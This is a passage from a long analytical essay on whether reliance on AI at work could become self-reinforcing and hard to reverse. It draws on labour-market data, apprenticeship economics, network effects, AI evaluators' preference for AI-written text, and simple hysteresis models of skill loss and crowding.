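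A shortfall of 19% is serious for the young people who can't find work, but it would not leave a profession without experts. If it persists, exposed occupations will have about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience in the mid-2030s than they otherwise would. Employers would pay more for these people and take longer to find them. The translation agency, by contrast, stopped hiring altogether.

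The beginners who were never hired would not be ready to step in later either. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*, reports that many graduates in the affected subjects now work in shops and restaurants. A firm that hired them in 2035 would get people with an old degree and no relevant experience, and have to train them from the beginning.

### Is AI the cause?

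US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic. Either change could have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

Several of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results count against interest rates as the main explanation. The occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or 17.8 points after adjusting for interest rates. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

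The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline in young people's employment may be that the decline varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model, Claude, mainly to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the tasks, but not in the same way where it mostly helped. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce that pattern.

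Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 17.9-point fall to 9.1 points, which is only marginally significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

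Some of the decline is also a return to normal. Early in the pandemic, young people in the most exposed occupations gained 13 points on those in the least exposed. They have since lost about 30, which puts them about 17 points below where they started.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the payroll records overrepresent large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in these records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero.

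Other researchers have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than about 2%. But their data end in 2024, and the American gap has grown since then. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found slower wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, but no detectable effect on employment. Junior hiring could still have fallen, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample and would barely affect an average over all ages.

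Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that remote work explains much of the apparent connection between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as the payroll records allowed and still found a connection with AI. News coverage in September 2026 was also divided. Hale's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (2026) covers a report that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks new research on college majors strengthens the case that AI is to blame, though the slump in technology hiring remains part of the explanation.

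Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is more informative. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared about 285,000 American firms and found that adopters cut back on junior staff, mainly by hiring fewer, while the number of senior staff did not fall. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer juniors may be the most eager to buy it. AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in junior hiring, but these studies cannot show how much.

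### Who pays for the trainee?

In an invented example, a trainee solicitor earns £40,000 a year, takes up £50,000 worth of senior colleagues' time and does £90,000 worth of routine document review, so the firm can train them without losing money. If AI could do the same review for £10,000, the trainee's work would be worth only £10,000, and the firm would lose £80,000 a year on each trainee.

The firm could try to recover the money later by paying qualified solicitors less than they are worth, but a rival could then hire them away. Even if trainees worked for nothing, the firm would still lose £40,000 a year on each of them, and few trainees could afford to pay the firm that amount.

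Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model apprenticeship as an exchange of routine work for training. The expert passes on knowledge gradually so that apprentices stay long enough to do their share of the work. When AI does the routine work, apprentices have less to offer in return. But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, and apprentices will then accept more years of low pay to become one. In the model, apprenticeship survives if AI raises the value of expertise enough to make up for the lost value of beginners' work.

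Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) examines how reduced training of juniors affects the whole economy. Juniors learn by working with seniors, so when AI lets seniors do more on their own, output rises immediately but the next generation learns less. A firm that saves on juniors today does not bear the loss when other firms lack experts in 20 years. Ide's rough calculations suggest that this could reduce annual growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, which would leave output about 1.5% to 10% lower after 30 years than it would otherwise be.

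If AI became expensive again, the trainee's document review would regain its value and firms would have a reason to train people, so slower growth is not in itself hysteresis. But a shortage of teachers might stop firms from training them.

Suppose a profession has 20 experts, each of whom can train one person at a time, and training takes three years. No new people join, and each year 4% of the original number retire. After ten years, 12 experts are left, and they can train the missing eight in three years. After about 22 years, only two are left. They can train two more, those four can train another four, and so on, so getting back to 20 experts takes 12 years, even if nobody else retires in the meantime. In this example, roughly doubling the time without new recruits quadruples the recovery time. Once the last expert has retired, the profession has to relearn the work from books and by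 trial and error.

### AI as a teacher

The shortage of teachers matters less if AI can teach. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the software's replies were modelled on the chats of the company's best agents, and new agents gained the most. After two months with the software, they did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Newcomers learned methods through the software that they would otherwise have picked up slowly from colleagues, or not at all.

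Software can also preserve knowledge that used to leave with the staff. The new drawings at Barrow set out the steps for building each section of a submarine, steps that the older craftsmen had known from memory. The drawings confused the workers and caused delays at first, but they should reduce the damage from the next gap in orders.

This works best for knowledge that gets recorded during the work. A support agent's skill is largely visible in the chat, but a bomb designer may never write down doubts about a small change. Fogbank's makers could not have told an AI system about the impurity, because they didn't know about it. The software's examples also go out of date. If the company launches a new product and no skilled agents are left to work out how to support it, the software will have no new examples to learn from.

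Beginners may also have less reason to learn. In Ide's model, AI that gives juniors access to expert advice makes up for some of the lost training, but it can also discourage them from getting hands-on experience. Researcher Matt Beane told Communications of the ACM that AI often makes senior engineers faster while undermining junior ones, who learn by working with them. A firm that used AI only as a teacher would still have to give juniors work that the AI could do more cheaply, so the question of who pays for their training would remain.

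Whether AI could help an organisation return to human work also depends on why the organisation is giving up the AI. A radiology department whose supplier has tripled its price may still be able to afford the software for a few hours of teaching a week. If the supplier has gone out of business, the department will have lost the software for teaching as well as for reading scans.

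## Whether AI becomes more useful as more people use it

Lost skill and missing staff make it harder to work without AI, and other people's use of AI may make it more rewarding to keep using it. A translation agency that had kept all its translators in practice could stop using AI at any time. But if other agencies kept using it, the agency might lose clients who had grown used to overnight delivery.

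### What counts as a network effect

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct from indirect network effects. Telephones have a direct effect because each new owner gives the others one more person to call. An effect is indirect when more users attract something else of value. For example, companies write more software for a kind of computer that more people own.

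In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network of y users. They assume that each new user adds less value than the last. The term r corresponds to the stand-alone benefit, b, and v(y) to the network effect, n.

Most delegation to AI has no direct network effect. For example, a translator can have AI translate a contract even if nobody else uses AI. Any network effect in such cases would have to be indirect, and it is easy to confuse with other things that help AI spread.

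Economies of scale lower the cost of supplying a product without making it more useful. If a translation model costs £100 million to train, a supplier with one million customers has to recover £100 from each, and a supplier with ten million only £10. The larger supplier's translations are no better, and its customers gain only if competition forces it to pass on the saving.

AI use can also spread through imitation. Lambiotte's translators copy each other, even though the value of AI to each of them doesn't depend on how many others use it.

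Competition is the hardest thing to tell apart from a network effect. Suppose two agencies share £10 million of work a year, and AI costs each user £1 million. If both or neither use AI, they get £5 million of work each. If only one uses it, that agency gets £7 million and the other gets £3 million. Adopting AI therefore brings an agency £2 million of extra work whatever its rival does. Both adopt it, and each ends up £1 million worse off than if neither had. But each would drop AI if its cost rose above £2 million, the same price above which it would have refused to adopt it.

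Competition creates a gap between the two thresholds only if working without AI hurts an agency more when more of its rivals use AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) assumes such a penalty for falling behind a common benchmark. Everyone in that model would prefer less AI use overall, but each person has a reason to keep using it. Something similar could happen among agencies if clients started to reject slow bids once most agencies could deliver overnight.

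### Learning from users' data

Suppliers can use their customers' corrections to improve a model, and the better model attracts more customers, who provide more corrections. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright call this a data network effect only when what a supplier learns from some users helps others. A smart thermostat mostly learns about its own household, which makes changing brands less attractive to that household but doesn't improve the product for others.

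Data network effects are probably weaker than ordinary ones, because a new supplier can buy data or write better algorithms, whereas a new telephone network has to attract users. A supplier may also get most of the useful data from a fairly small number of customers. In speech recognition, better algorithms and public datasets have removed most of the advantage of having data from one's own customers.

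If half the subscribers leave a telephone network, the rest immediately have fewer people to call, whereas a translation model that loses half its users still translates as well as before. This further difference matters more for a return to unaided work. Past use has raised the model's stand-alone benefit, but that benefit does not depend on how many people use it now. With fewer users, the model would improve more slowly and might gradually fall behind changes in language and law.

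### Connections and deadlines

AI is more useful when it can open a firm's files, search its records and fill in its forms. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A company that makes accounting software can now write one connector that works with many AI systems. Writing a connector becomes more worthwhile as more people use AI, just as writing software for a computer becomes more worthwhile as more people use that computer.

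These connectors would still exist if some users left. A bigger obstacle to leaving might be losing what people need to work without AI. If most customers reach their accounts through AI, the company may stop maintaining the screens where people used to enter invoices. Nobody appears to have measured the size of either effect.

Clients' expectations could have a similar effect. Suppose a translator can do 2,500 words a day unaided, and a client who is used to AI sends a 25,000-word contract on Monday and wants it on Tuesday. If only one agency gave up AI, it would need ten translators to meet that deadline, or would have to ask for two weeks to do the job with one. If every agency gave up AI, the client would have to send contracts earlier. This is a network effect because each agency's deadline depends on how many others use AI.

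In academic publishing, AI use by authors can put pressure on reviewers. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), submissions to the journal Organization Science rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and the editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts. Someone has to read these extra submissions, and more than 30% of the journal's referee reports now show some AI use. At ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, a detector classified about 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated. These figures don't show that the extra papers caused reviewers to use AI, since they might have done so anyway to save time.

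### AI evaluators that prefer AI-written text

If an AI system chooses between two pieces of writing, it may favour the one that another AI system wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A person and a language model had each described every item, and either the same model or a different one then had to pick one of the two versions. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the results were:

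| | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because the AI versions might simply have been better, but only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the AI versions, the gaps were smaller, and for films there was no gap. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written what, so they may not be reacting to AI authorship itself.

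The effect could matter in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before generative AI was widespread and had models rewrite only the opening summary. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the original, even when human judges thought the original was better. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

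Each applicant who uses AI tends to make it less valuable to the others. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for four interviews, and an AI-written summary always makes success 60% more likely. If nobody else uses AI, an applicant who starts using it raises their chance from 40% to 60%. If the other nine already use it, the chance rises by less, from 26% to 40%.

AI becomes more valuable to applicants as more employers screen with it. If half of employers screened with AI and the other half had no preference, the 60% advantage would average about 30%. A feedback loop would form if applicants' use of AI also led more employers to screen with it. That is plausible, since people who can produce an application in a minute will probably send more of them, giving employers more to screen. No one seems to have measured both effects in the same job market.

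Outside experiments, the preference is harder to find. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. This difference disappeared after accounting for the quality of the papers, because reviewers who used AI were more generous to weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

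In *LLM-REVal* (2025), where the reviewers were AI systems, AI-written papers did get significantly higher scores than human ones. The preference may therefore matter mainly when no person is involved in the decision. Employers can also reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by letting smaller models vote alongside it. Both they and Laurito and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

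### Changing supplier without giving up AI

Depending on one AI supplier is different from depending on AI. Katz and Shapiro's examples include cars, whose owners depend on their own brand's repair shops, and record players, which can all play the same records. Someone with a record player could change brands freely but would still need a record player to play their records.

AI seems closer to the record player. A common protocol lets firms keep their connectors when they change models, and a client who needs a translated contract by a deadline doesn't care which model translated it. AI evaluators also seem to mostly share the same tastes. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of Laurito and colleagues' comparisons and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict. The margin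 of error, −0.8 to 4.6 points, includes zero. By contrast, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

The results for résumés were less consistent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to other models' summaries, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Some suppliers will try to make switching harder. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in a survey of research on lock-in that firms probably choose incompatible products too often, because incompatibility is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms. An agency whose model has learned its glossary and house style over several years has a reason to stay, even if a rival translates better.

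If switching is easy, a hospital whose supplier triples its price can buy from someone else, so it never has to find out whether its radiologists can manage without software. Easy switching would not help if a court ruling, a shared security flaw or a shortage of computer chips affected every supplier at once. It might even increase reliance on AI by reducing the fear of depending on one supplier, which is a good reason for caution.

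In Katz and Shapiro's model, several outcomes are possible when products are incompatible, and one firm may dominate simply because buyers expect it to. If all products are compatible, there is only one outcome, with a single level of total use. Some buyers would want the product even without a network, and each extra user adds less value than the last, so use grows to a certain level and stops. A network effect can therefore make AI more popular without creating a second stable state.

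### When more users make AI less useful

AI can help individual writers while making their work more alike. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated short stories higher when the writers had received ideas from AI, and less creative writers gained most, but the AI-assisted stories resembled each other more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay.

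*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that seeing AI suggestions makes people's own writing more similar, even when they don't copy them. It is unclear how general this effect is. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) says that most of the studies it reviews compare purely AI-written text with purely human text, which is not how most people write.

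Similar work is worth less only where originality matters. An editor who receives fifty stories with the same twist will want something different, which gives an advantage to writers who work without AI. But two correct readings of a mammogram should agree, and a translation of a warranty clause doesn't need to be original. Similarity could therefore limit reliance on AI in fiction, advertising and some research, but probably not in radiology or legal translation.

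AI suppliers could also solve the problem by making their systems' output more varied. This would benefit readers, but Frigerio and colleagues find that it can make widespread AI use harder to reverse, because it removes a reason to go back to unaided work.

Congestion also hurts authors who don't use AI, so it gives nobody a reason to stop using it. If a journal has room for ten papers and submissions rise by 42%, from 100 to 142, an average author's chance of acceptance falls from 10% to 7%. Editors then have more to read, which gives them more reason to use AI themselves. Congestion would encourage authors to go back to writing without AI only if editors began to favour human-written papers and could reliably recognise them.

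### Could AI use up the knowledge it depends on?

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when AI provides the knowledge about the patient directly. The doctor then has less reason to work through the case, and ignores the benefit to the profession because it goes to other people. General medical knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear, so it shrinks if doctors put too little effort into replacing what is outdated.

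In this model, advice about a particular patient is worthless without general knowledge. Excellent AI could therefore lead to what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, a state in which nobody can use the AI's recommendations.

Whether this happens depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when it benefits them less. In the model, effort e reduces a person's utility by e^α/α, where α is above 1. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the state with no general knowledge is stable if α is below 1.25 and unstable if it is above.

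The value of α determines how strongly effort responds to incentives. People work until the burden of a little more effort equals its payoff. When effort is already low, it is therefore proportional to the payoff raised to the power 1/(α − 1), which is the fourth power when α is 1.25. Halving the payoff would then reduce effort to a sixteenth of its previous level.

The fourth power is the dividing line because, when little knowledge is left, it makes people's effort fall as fast as the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge. If the stock falls to a hundredth of its size, the payoff from effort falls to about a tenth, and the effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a ten-thousandth. If effort varies with the fourth power of the payoff, it also falls to a ten-thousandth. If people respond more sharply than this, they do too little to maintain even the small stock that is left.

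Very few doctors would cut their effort to less than a sixteenth of its former level because the return on it halved. Licensing rules and fear of lawsuits would stop many of them. In its summary of the paper, the MIT Stone Center notes that AI would erode collective knowledge but not eliminate it where training is mandatory. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make the same criticism more strongly in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The whole result depends on how people adjust their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure.

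The condition for collapse does not depend on how good the AI is, or on whether there is any. If α is below 1.25, a society with very little general knowledge would lose what it had even without AI, and could never have built up medicine. People did build it up, so either they respond less sharply than the condition requires, or something outside the model, such as curiosity, keeps them learning.

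More accurate AI raises the amount of knowledge a society needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy no amount is enough. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider temporarily banning such AI to rebuild knowledge, then permanently limiting its accuracy. Their model implies that the ban would work only if society still had enough knowledge to recover without AI.

In the model, declining knowledge makes AI's advice less useful, but it also reduces the value of a person's own effort in the same proportion. Unlike crowding in fiction, it therefore gives nobody an advantage for avoiding AI, and would not by itself send people back to unaided work.

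The best evidence that AI use reduces shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may be doing so in private chats and company documents. Either way, the public has fewer new answers to learn from.

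AI can also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to allow for this, knowledge settles at a low level instead of disappearing. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older experts who go on teaching, because its generations don't overlap, and nobody who studies for pleasure, because everyone in it has the same preferences.

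### The argument over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often network effects keep people using a worse product. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Few people adopted the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

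Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy tests had serious flaws and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A 1956 test for the US General Services Administration found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout. If QWERTY is about as good, its survival does not show that anyone is stuck with a worse layout.

Anyone can now switch a computer to the Dvorak keyboard layout in seconds, whatever their colleagues use, and hardly anyone does. The network effect has mostly gone, but retraining still takes weeks and the gain is small or uncertain. When people keep using a technology because retraining takes effort, it can look just like network lock-in.

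Similarly, a hospital that keeps its AI software after a price rise may do so because the software is still worth the money. To show that a network effect was responsible, a researcher would need to find that unaided work had become better value for the hospital, leaving aside what other organisations used, and that those organisations' use of AI kept the hospital from switching.

### Which effects would outlast the benefit

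Suppose b rises to 1.1, every translation agency adopts AI, and b then falls to 0.8. An agency with skilled translators would then do better without AI if it were the only agency in the market. What suppliers have learned from users' data would not give it a further reason to keep using AI, because the 0.8 already includes the effect of that learning.

Clients' deadlines might well make it hard for a translation agency to stop using AI. One agency cannot change them, and they would stay short as long as most of its rivals used AI. Large clients could relax them fairly quickly, though, if they wanted human translations enough to wait for them. Software that people can no longer operate without AI would be slower to change, since someone would have to rebuild it.

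AI evaluators would give people a lasting reason to use AI, but mainly to improve their wording. When Xu and colleagues had models polish existing résumé summaries instead of writing new ones, most of the models still preferred their own versions to the originals. Applicants could therefore write their own applications and have AI revise the final draft. They would keep using AI and paying the price of access, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax", but they wouldn't need to delegate the thinking behind the text.

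These network effects matter little in radiology. Knowing where a tumour is helps a surgeon just as much whether or not other hospitals use software to find tumours. Any large gap between the thresholds in radiology would therefore have to come from lost skill and missing staff, whereas a translation agency could face a large gap even if its translators had lost no skill.

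## What the two loops do together

A translation agency that wanted to give up AI could find that its translators were out of practice and its clients expected overnight delivery. It might cope with either problem alone. Whether a whole profession could get stuck using AI depends on the combined strength of the two loops relative to opposing forces such as crowding.

Frigerio and colleagues model one loop and one opposing force. As in Lambiotte's model, people copy coworkers who seem to be doing better, and their skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. The opposing force is crowding, which reduces the value of AI-assisted work from b for a lone user to b − c when everyone uses AI.

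### Skill loss against crowding

The simplest version of the model treats everyone as having the same skill. Once adoption settles at x, that skill is 1 − x, so the advantage of AI over unaided work is:

AI's advantage = (b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

If c is below 1, skill loss outweighs crowding, and AI's advantage grows as more people use it. Suppose c is 0.25 and b is 0.6. When 10% of people use AI, unaided work is worth 0.9 and AI-assisted work 0.575, so AI use declines. When 90% use it, unaided work is worth 0.1 and AI-assisted work 0.375, so AI use spreads. Zero use and universal use are therefore both stable, as they are for any b between 0.25 and 1 when c is 0.25.

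People also change their habits for no particular reason, which makes it harder for a population to stay at either extreme. With such changes, two stable states exist for some values of b only if:

1 − c > 8m

Here m is the rate of random changes, relative to how strongly results influence copying. Frigerio and colleagues mostly use an m of 0.002, or about one random change per 2,000 reconsiderations in their simulations. At that value, skill loss has to exceed crowding by only 0.016, and the two-state range is 0.33–0.92 instead of 0.25–1. In Lambiotte's population, where 2% of reconsiderations end in a random choice, the required margin would be about 0.10.

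The range shrinks much more when each person has their own skill. People who work without AI are then more skilled than average, so unaided work loses its appeal more slowly as AI spreads. This reduces the strength of the skill loop from 1 to 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the persistence ratio. When ρ is about 1, the loop is half as strong, and the two-state range is only 0.79–0.96. In simulations of 4,000 people, the population switched between the two states at about these values.

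With this much crowding, the range disappears once ρ passes about 2.8. The rough estimates of ρ from the Gallup data were 2.9 or higher, so skill loss alone might not produce hysteresis in a profession where originality matters this much.

Two stable states also matter only if b falls between the thresholds. Frigerio and colleagues note that in blind comparisons, AI does better than people on closed, structured tasks and worse on open-ended ones. For some closed tasks, b may already be above 1, in which case people would adopt AI regardless of their history.

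### Why more varied AI output makes return harder

Crowding depends on how alike AI-assisted work is. Suppose human short-story writers use ten plots equally often, so two of their stories share a plot 10% of the time. An AI system uses its favourite plot in about 44% of stories and the other nine equally often, so two of its stories share a plot about 22.5% of the time. Frigerio and colleagues multiply the difference, 0.125, by the penalty for resembling a competitor. In their example this penalty is 2, so c is 0.25.

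If the developer reduces the favourite plot's share to about 31%, two AI stories match only 15% of the time and c falls to 0.10. When ρ is 1, the thresholds change as follows:

| | c = 0.25 | c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption threshold | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Return threshold | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Making AI-assisted stories more varied hardly moves the adoption threshold, because a writer who takes up AI before almost anyone else has few similar stories to compete with. In a population that already relies on AI, a writer competes with AI-assisted stories all the time, so more variety removes much of the penalty for using AI. That also removes a reason to go back to unaided writing.

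More varied output also means AI users must keep more of their skill for the population to avoid having two stable states. By Frigerio and colleagues' formula, they would need to keep about 47% when c is 0.25 and 77% when c is 0.10.

A developer who fixes one problem with widespread AI use could therefore make another worse. This doesn't make repetitive AI desirable, because readers benefit from variety and the comparison holds everything else fixed, including b and how much readers value originality.

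### Adding a network effect

Neither Frigerio and colleagues nor Lambiotte include a network effect. The calculation that follows is an uncalibrated extension made here, not a published result. It adds n times x to the value of AI-assisted work, so that a user gains nothing extra when nobody else uses AI and n when everyone does. If results have little influence on copying (weak selection) and nobody changes at random:

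AI's advantage = b − 1 + [1/(1 + ρ) + n − c]x

When nobody uses AI, x is 0 and the whole bracket drops out. The adoption threshold is therefore still 1, however strong the network effect. When everyone uses AI, x is 1, and the advantage disappears at:

Return threshold = ρ/(1 + ρ) + c − n

Suppose ρ is 0.4, c is 0.15 and n is 0.2. If everyone used AI, each user would gain a fifth of the value of expert work from the network effect and lose slightly less to crowding. The network effect lowers the return threshold from 0.44 to 0.24.

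If b fell to 0.3, for example, AI-assisted work would be worth 0.15 after crowding. People who gave up AI would average 0.29 while they held out, so others would copy them and the population would return to working without AI. With the network effect, AI-assisted work would be worth 0.35, and the people who gave it up would mostly go back to using AI.

### When relearning slows down too

Now suppose the profession's experienced teachers have retired and its training posts have gone. Relearning takes ten times as long, so a translator needs 35 weeks instead of three and a half to regain half of the lost skill. The ρ for relearning falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Skills still fade at their old speed, but Lambiotte showed that the speed of fading doesn't affect the return threshold.

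| Return threshold, with c = 0.15 | No network effect | n = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills never fade | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Skills fade, normal relearning | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Skills fade, slow relearning | 0.19 | −0.01 |

With slow relearning but no network effect, people go back to unaided work once b falls below 0.19. With a network effect but no skill loss, they go back once b falls below 0.95, which is barely a gap. With both, they don't go back at any positive value of b.

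Even if AI-assisted work were worthless to a lone user, a translator in a population of AI users would still get 0.05 from it, since the network effect adds 0.2 and crowding takes away 0.15. Translators who gave up AI would average only 0.04, because most would go back to it before relearning much.

Slow relearning also lets the population tip into dependence at a lower level of AI use. Suppose b is 0.6 and the network effect is present. With normal relearning, AI use has to pass about 52% before it keeps spreading, assuming skills have had time to settle. With slow relearning, it only has to pass about 9%, because more of the people working without AI are still out of practice.

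### How much weight the result can bear

The threshold of −0.01 is so close to zero that small changes to the model can make it positive. If people make random changes at Frigerio and colleagues' rate, it rises to about 0.03. The population can then return, but only after AI-assisted work has lost 97% of its value, so in practice a profession is not much freer than if it could never return.

The assumed ρ matters more. The Gallup data and a half-life of 48 days gave return thresholds between 0.74 and 0.92 without crowding or a network effect. With the same c and n as in the table, the thresholds would be 0.69 to 0.87. If relearning were ten times slower than forgetting, they would be about 0.17 to 0.48. These gaps are wide, but all of them still allow a return. Even at the lowest of these estimates, n would have to be above 0.37 to make return impossible.

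Nobody has measured n or c on this scale, let alone n, c and ρ for the same task. The fourth premise is possible under the models, but without those measurements researchers have not shown that it holds for any profession.

The result also depends on people copying each other without planning ahead. Even if everyone else uses AI, a translator who relearns at the slow rate and discounts the future by 10% a year does better by returning to unaided work as soon as b falls below 0.86. But foresight helps only with the skill part of the gap, because the translator cannot make clients relax their deadlines.

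As with a single user, the thresholds describe what people choose to do while AI is available. If a court banned AI translation, the network effect would disappear and translators would have to relearn their skills, however slowly.

### When crowding wins

Crowding can also be strong enough to remove the two states. Suppose fiction readers value originality so much that c is 1.2, while ρ is 0.4 and n is 0.2 as before. The return threshold is then 1.29, above the adoption threshold of 1.

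When b is between 1 and 1.29, neither zero nor full adoption is stable. The first writer to try AI has an advantage, and if everyone uses it, a writer who gives it up can do better by being different. Adoption therefore settles in between, at 35% when b is 1.1 and 70% when b is 1.2. If b rises from 1.1 to 1.2 and falls back, adoption rises and falls with it, so there is no hysteresis.

A population with stable partial adoption can still be divided in skill. Frigerio and colleagues simulated three populations with a c of 1.2. In each, about 40% of people used AI at any time and the average skill was about 0.6. When ρ was 0.03, people switched so often that nearly everyone's skill was close to the average. When ρ was 3, most people had either nearly full skill or almost none. Persistent habits make it easier for a population to return, but they concentrate skill in fewer people.

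Two stable states can persist even when crowding is strong, because crowding need not grow in proportion to adoption. A few similar stories might bother nobody, while hundreds would ruin the market. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, crowding grows with the square of adoption. With a c of 1 and a b of 0.85, the simplest version of the model has one stable state with no AI use and another with 82% adoption, with a tipping point at 18%. If crowding grew in proportion to adoption with the same c, there would be only one stable state.

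The reverse is also possible if the first few similar stories cause most of the harm. With a c of 1.2, a b of 1.28 and crowding that grows with the square root of adoption, the population can settle at 10% or at complete reliance. Frigerio and colleagues think an existing estimate of crowding among AI-generated ideas fits this second pattern. If they are right, an industry could look safely mixed for years and still tip into full reliance after a period of low prices.

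### Adding and multiplying

In the extended model, the effects of the two loops add. The network effect lowers the return threshold by 0.2 in every row of the table, whether or not people have lost any skill. In the last row, the population gets stuck only because the reductions from skill loss and the network effect together push the threshold below zero.

The loops would strengthen each other if one affected how fast the other worked. For example, clients who expect overnight delivery leave a returning translator little time to practise. Suppose widespread AI use has its network effect of 0.2 and also halves the speed of relearning, ρ, from 0.4 to 0.2. The return threshold then falls from 0.44 to 0.12, a drop of 0.32 instead of 0.20. Skill loss could also strengthen the network effect, since software companies have less reason to maintain manual screens that few people know how to use.

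The last row of the table assumes slow relearning. In a real profession, relearning would probably slow gradually as AI spreads and teachers retire.

However, the extended model assumes that other people's AI use adds a fixed amount to the value of AI-assisted work, even if the AI itself is useless. That seems wrong for deadlines, because nobody benefits from getting a worthless translation overnight. If universal use instead multiplied the value of AI-assisted work by 1.2, the return thresholds would be 0.36 with normal relearning and 0.16 with slow relearning. They could never fall below zero, so withdrawing from AI delegation would always remain possible. A fixed addition is more plausible where an AI evaluator favours AI-written text regardless of its quality.

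Loops that interact don't necessarily produce hysteresis either. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models human ability, data quality and AI capability as all affecting one another. When people do enough of their own thinking, all three improve together. Once people hand over more than a critical amount, that state becomes unstable and the system moves to one with less diverse knowledge. But the threshold is transcritical, meaning that one state loses stability exactly where another gains it. Near the threshold, the two are never stable under the same conditions, so handing over slightly less should be enough to reverse the change, though perhaps slowly.

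### AI use as an epidemic

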